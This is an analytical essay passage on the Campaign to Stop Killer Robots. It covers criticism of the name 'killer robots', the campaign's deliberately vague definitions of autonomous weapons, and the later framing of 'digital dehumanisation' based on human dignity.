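Karlin Lillington, a technology columnist, agreed with the campaign's aims but disliked its name. In her 2015 Irish Times article, *A very serious issue lies behind the ‘killer robots’ mockery*, she accepted that "killer robots" would get more attention than "autonomous weapons" but doubted that this helped the cause much. She thought the phrase fixed a serious issue in people's minds as "a kind of jovial silly season topic" and, worse, might make some people look forward to a future that resembled their favourite films and games.

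Lillington was writing about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 2,000 other experts. The letter called for a ban on "autonomous weapons" and warned that states, terrorists and criminals would misuse them. One science website ran the headline "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", although, as Lillington pointed out, the letter had said nothing about robots taking over. Her example partly undercuts her case, because the letter's sober wording did not prevent a silly headline. But the campaign had been promoting the phrase "killer robots" for more than two years by then and may have influenced the headline.

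One of Carpenter's readers made a similar objection under her 2013 blog post, asking why anyone would use "comic-book like language for such a serious issue". Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test whether the label helped or hurt, and had found that it made little difference either way. But she asked respondents whether they opposed the weapons and supported a campaign against them, not whether they thought the subject was urgent or would trust an organisation with that name. People who found the term funny and gave the subject no more thought could still have said they opposed the weapons.

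Carpenter also suggested, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, that science-fiction jokes can ease tension and create fellow feeling among specialists who disagree about serious matters. The American officials who wanted the campaign's stickers in 2016 fit this description well. But the joke worked on people who already knew the subject, while Lillington was worried about those unfamiliar with it.

The official term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", has an unintentionally comic acronym. When researchers at the University of British Columbia surveyed internet users about these weapons, they received answers such as "We have to ban all LAWS", which the NZ Herald quoted.

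### Whether it means anything definite

Even a supporter such as Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics found the name a little sensationalist and unspecific. Organisations that supported the same cause defined it differently. Eveleth reported that Clearpath took a killer robot to be one that could decide to use lethal force without human intervention. Human Rights Watch also included robots that could choose to use non-lethal force against a person.

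Wareham did not see this as an oversight, since she had told Eveleth about the push away from a single definition. Human Rights Watch was looking for rules that might cover anything from one weapon to a whole strategy of attack, while Clearpath could not control how its military customers used its robots. A precise definition would have forced some of these allies to disagree in public before governments had started to negotiate.

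Chris Jenks, a law professor who had researched drones for the Pentagon, thought the vagueness hid a serious difficulty. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, he argued that weapons already in service could "select and engage targets without human intervention", and gave the American Patriot air defence system as an example. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a British fighter for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. If the definition covers the Patriot, a ban would require states to give up weapons they already rely on, which Jenks considered unrealistic.

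Wareham replied that Patriot systems were "absolutely not" within the scope of the proposed ban. She said the ban was preemptive and that "the governments are in charge here", because they would decide how to define the weapons. This accurately describes treaty-making but is a weak answer to Jenks. If governments decide the definition, Wareham could not promise that it would exclude the Patriot. Calling the ban preemptive also doesn't explain why an existing weapon that fits the wording should be exempt.

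Other campaigners gave Topol a better reason. They had no problem with defensive weapons but worried about offensive ones, partly because those may target people. This reasoning would exclude the Patriot, which is meant to hit missiles and aircraft, although the British crew's deaths show that a weapon aimed at objects can still kill people. Topol found the line between defence and offence unclear. She also reported that the campaign called some existing offensive systems "precursor weapons", a category that was "hazy on purpose". Countries such as the United States did not want to discuss technology they already had, so campaigners left it out to have a discussion at all.

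Heather Roff, a research scientist at Arizona State University, was concerned about weapons that could soon exist. She told Topol that it would not take much to add facial recognition to a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target. An operator could then select a person's face, and the munition could find and kill that person months later. A human would have chosen the target, but nobody would have decided on the attack at the time, when the target might be in a crowd. Topol asked whether the campaign's demand covered such a system. "I don't think they know," Roff said, adding that there was "a big grey area that the campaign doesn't address".

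A different name would not settle either of these cases. Jenks was quoting the technical definition of LAWS, and Roff's question was about how specific and how recent a human decision has to be. Scharre described a similar problem with the more sober term "autonomous weapon" in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He had seen heated disagreements at the United Nations in which people talked past each other because the term made some of them think of a Terminator and others of something quite different. This confusion arose without the term "killer robots", though that term may make it worse by suggesting a machine with a body and a will of its own.

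The vagueness was more useful early on than later. It allowed a robotics company and a human rights organisation to work together, and it allowed the United States to attend a meeting about weapons without discussing its own. But a treaty has to be specific enough for an army to know whether it can keep a particular missile battery. Jenks suspected some states of "willful confusion" because they cared more about appearing to work towards an agreement than about reaching one. The campaign made that easier by leaving the definitions to governments.

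### Whether it brought press coverage

These surveys all measure opinion, but Wareham's main claim for the name was that it got attention. A survey cannot easily test that claim, because everyone who responds is already paying attention. If the phrase had drawn a million more people to the subject without changing their opinions, Carpenter's experiment would still have found no effect.

Carpenter wrote in 2013 that the campaign's name did "seem to have an impact on media coverage", and told a reader that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, the label "was always more about engaging the media, which seems to have worked". A year later she called it a myth that the issue got media attention because of the name, since journalists had been invoking "The Terminator" since at least 2007. These statements are compatible if the name increased or prolonged existing coverage, but she did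 not measure the size of that effect.

She was more confident about the source of the Hollywood material, most of which she found came from the media and independent bloggers rather than the campaign's member organisations. Some people associated with the campaign did write opinion pieces that ran under science-fiction headlines, but editors usually choose the headlines and pictures, and authors told her they were often surprised and dismayed by the results. This clears the campaigners of some of the blame, although the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" makes science-fiction pictures an obvious choice for editors.

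Researchers could test whether the name increased press coverage by sending journalists the same press release under two headlines, one with "killer robots" and one without, and counting how many wrote about each version, but nobody seems to have tried this. Counting newspaper stories before and after April 2013 would not isolate the name's effect, because the name arrived together with a new coalition, a Nobel laureate and a publicity event with a robot in Parliament Square.

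## "Digital dehumanisation" as a second vocabulary

From 2020, campaigners against killer robots also spoke of "digital dehumanisation". The term doesn't mention robots or killing, and it doesn't sound like science fiction. It refers to something computers already do to people, with autonomous weapons as the worst case.

### From a sensor to a decision

Stop Killer Robots gives its fullest definition of digital dehumanisation in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a short explainer by Catherine Connolly, who manages the campaign's research on automated decisions. Connolly defines it as the process of reducing humans to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions "that negatively affect their lives". The process deprives people of dignity and removes or replaces human responsibility. She writes that digitising information about people "is not always problematic",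 but that it makes digital dehumanisation more likely.

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure something about a person, such as weight, heat or movement. Software then compares the measurements with a target profile. If they match, the weapon applies force without anyone checking the match first.

The idea of a target profile comes from earlier work by a member of the campaign. Article 36's *Target profiles*, which Richard Moyes wrote in August 2019, describes one as "a pattern of sensor data that is taken to represent a target". His simplest example is the landmine. A typical antipersonnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms. The army that laid it wanted to hit enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat fits the profile too. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things weigh that much. A weapon with a camera and image-recognition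 software can have a far more elaborate profile, but its users still have to worry about other things that fit it.

Landmines also show that this kind of dehumanisation doesn't require digital technology. A mine's target profile can be just the weight needed to compress a spring, which reduces a person to a weight just as software would. Wareham made this connection in her SafeGround interview, saying that the treaty against antipersonnel mines had dealt with "the dumb end" of the problem.

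Connolly places weapons at the severe end of a scale of harms from automated decisions. Algorithms do less severe harm when they give students unfair grades, refuse people mortgages or wrongly flag welfare claimants for fraud. Facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, are closer to weapons on the scale because they can put the wrong person in jail. She compares police software that measures the distance between someone's eyes with a weapon that measures body heat, since both turn a body into numbers and look for a match.

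One weakness of the comparison is that facial recognition usually looks for a particular individual, and a police officer still makes the arrest. An autonomous weapon's target profile can describe a whole class of people, and no person decides whether to fire after a match. Many of Connolly's civilian examples therefore look more like software that recommends targets than like an autonomous weapon.

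### Where the term came from

The earliest recorded use of the term by anyone in the campaign seems to be in Wareham's podcast interview, published on 1 September 2020. The interviewer had asked how social media and smartphones were connected to autonomous weapons. "We've got this notion of digital dehumanization," she replied, "about the need to defend our digital rights."

She focused mainly on what someone could do with the data. She said new systems were making it easier to "process and categorize people", which was dangerous if somebody wanted to kill an entire category of people and not just another soldier. Her example was Project Maven, in which the Pentagon wanted Google's software to identify objects in drone footage. Wareham had written to ask how the company could be sure that a search for objects would not become a search for targets. She didn't mention dignity in this answer,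 although it became central to the campaign's definition.

"We've got" suggests that campaigners were already using the phrase among themselves, so there is no good reason to credit Wareham with coining it. The idea was older. In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm argued that attacking people with autonomous weapons was dehumanising, and quoted a warning that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". In July 2020 the campaign held its first session at RightsCon, a conference for digital rights activists. The session was about how data fuels the development of these weapons, but the campaign's account of it, *Outreach at RightsCon* (Stop Killer Robots), does not use the phrase. When Human Rights Watch (2023) introduced the term to its newsletter readers, it credited the name only to "experts".

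Wareham did not turn "digital dehumanisation" into a slogan either. Wareham (2020), in *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch*, discussed the same subject that November without using the phrase. She urged people to value each other "not through calculation but through understanding", and said that weapons using sensors to identify people and apply force to them would fundamentally undermine human dignity. On the podcast two months earlier, she had asked for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but in November she asked states to prohibit "certain autonomous weapons systems", which is close to the campaign's present policy.

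Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, explained the term to a wider audience in *Digital Dehumanisation* in early 2021. She repeated several of the November statement's phrases, including the one about calculation and understanding, so the two texts probably drew on shared campaign language. She added facial recognition and predictive policing as examples, and wrote that killer robots would not see people, who "would be processed" instead.

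Wareham stepped down that March, and others spread the term. Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, applied it to welfare, work and immigration systems in *No Dehumanising Tech*, a post for the campaign. She discussed the idea on a RightsCon panel in June 2021, which Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* describes. Another panellist, Mutale Nkonde, spoke of "old racism using new machines". Sarah Shoker warned that assumptions about "military-aged males" can put boys as young as 15 in the category of combatants.

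In November 2021, Amnesty International UK promoted a face-scanning social media filter meant to show what killer robots could soon do, and warned that the weapons would "intensify the digital dehumanisation of society". The campaign followed Connolly's 2022 explainer with a series of videos and articles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, the term was also a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023.

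Later that month, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for human control over force "to prevent further dehumanization of warfare". The campaigners may have influenced this wording, but the states used "dehumanization" without "digital" and applied it only to war, leaving out the loans, exams and police cameras.

### Dignity before deaths

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer gave a strategic argument for this change of emphasis in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First*. They observed that the most prominent concern about the weapons was the danger to civilians. The legal basis for that concern is the principle of distinction, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants.

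That concern may weaken as the technology improves. If campaigners object that a sensor will mistake a farmer for a soldier, an engineer can promise a better sensor. Wareham's warning about "stupid" autonomous weapons is vulnerable to this reply, but an objection based on dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

Brehm had made the same distinction in Article 36's paper, separating the risk of "targeting the wrong people" from the wrong of "targeting people wrongly". The second objection concerns how a machine kills, "irrespective of its results". A commander can spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target. A program that fires on every match rules that out before anyone has considered the person it will kill. This objection applies to the killing of soldiers as well as civilians, whereas the principle of distinction gives little protection to a soldier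 who is still fighting.

The campaign's definition doesn't fully make this move, since it counts only decisions that affect people negatively. Suppose a bank's program approves one mortgage and refuses the next, using the same calculation. On Connolly's wording, it seems to dehumanise only the second applicant. But if reducing people to data is wrong in itself, both applicants have been wronged, and if the wrong lies in the refusal, "unfair" or "mistaken" would describe it well enough. SGI, a Buddhist organisation whose representative hosts the campaign's video series, omits "negatively" from its version, which is more consistent but covers almost every computerised decision about anybody.

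People who die inside a target pose another problem for the idea of digital dehumanisation. The Patriot battery that mistook a British fighter for a missile never reduced the two crew members to data, because it took no account of them at all. It would be strange to conclude that this respected their dignity more than a sensor that had detected two human bodies. The campaign can still defend treating weapons aimed at people more strictly because many weapons aimed at objects have legitimate defensive uses, but that is a practical argument rather than one about dignity.

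In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2019) advised against relying on the dignity objection alone, partly because other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. That seems right, and the campaign also raises other objections. Stop Killer Robots' *Problems with autonomous weapons* lists digital dehumanisation first among nine problems, and the others include biased algorithms, a lack of accountability and a destabilising arms race.

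Nobody seems to have called "digital dehumanisation" sensationalist in print, but the phrase is far less famous than "killer robots", so critics have had less reason to attack it. It is still a strong term. Nolan wrote that dehumanisation can be the first step towards "war, genocide, and other atrocities", and a sceptic could fairly ask whether the same word should describe exam software.

The term "digital dehumanisation" does avoid the image of a robot, but campaigners often use it alongside "killer robots". In its newsletter, Human Rights Watch conceded that killer robots were "the plot of a hundred science fiction movies" before warning that people would become "little more than data points".

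### Wider than the treaty

The breadth of the term helps with recruitment. In an article for Stop Killer Robots, the creative group Identity 2.0 observed that harmful technology is so widespread that people of all backgrounds can join in resisting it, including campaigners for workers' rights and opponents of state surveillance. The new vocabulary also partly makes up for the lack of victims in a campaign against future weapons, because it covers harm that has already happened. Nolan could write about Ibrahim Diallo, whose employer's computers repeatedly marked him as no longer employed and in effect fired him, though this is much less serious than a landmine injury.

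There is little evidence that the term wins people over. After RightsCon 2025, Stop Killer Robots reported that visitors to its booth were worried about the effects of reducing people to data, but people who attend a digital rights conference are likely to worry about that already. No published experiment seems to have tested this phrase the way Carpenter tested "killer robots".

Campaigners also disagree about how the civilian systems and the weapons are connected. Nolan called autonomous weapons the "only logical end" of digital dehumanisation, meaning that systems such as welfare software come first and the weapons follow. In its list of nine problems, the campaign instead puts the weapons first, warning that if people accept them, they will struggle to resist machine decisions elsewhere in their lives. Campaigners offer little evidence for either claim. A government can automate benefit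 payments without moving closer to automated killing, and it could ban the weapons without changing its benefits system.

The treaty the campaign wants would not affect the benefits system. Other laws already deal with some of these complaints. Nolan cites Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The new term fits the treaty best where the campaign demands a ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* makes that case, calling digital dehumanisation "inherent in such systems".

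Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. The campaign leaves Israel's Lavender system out of its proposed treaty because a person is supposed to decide on each attack, yet Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation*, the web page for its series, features an interview about a project on Lavender. Nolan gives an example that shows why a human decision may be a weak safeguard. In 2017 the United States immigration service changed a risk-assessment tool so that it always recommended detaining undocumented immigrants. Officers could override it, but few did, and detentions rose sharply. If commanders treat a list of targets in the same way, human approval does little to protect the people on it.

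Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, proposed dealing with this software separately. They called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules for them. The rules should, among other things, recognise people's right to refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems. Dealing with the software separately is clearer than stretching the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that doesn't fire anything. It also means the campaign could win its treaty and still have much digital dehumanisation to oppose, even in war.

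The term remains in use. Stop Killer Robots opens its main page on the issue with "growing digital dehumanisation", and a recent Human Rights Watch report calls for a treaty that "avoids digital dehumanization". But the campaign used different words for the Review Conference of November 2026. In a media briefing notice that appears below Nolan's post on its website, it warned that "Human control is hanging by a thread" and asked whether states would start treaty negotiations on "autonomous weapons systems".
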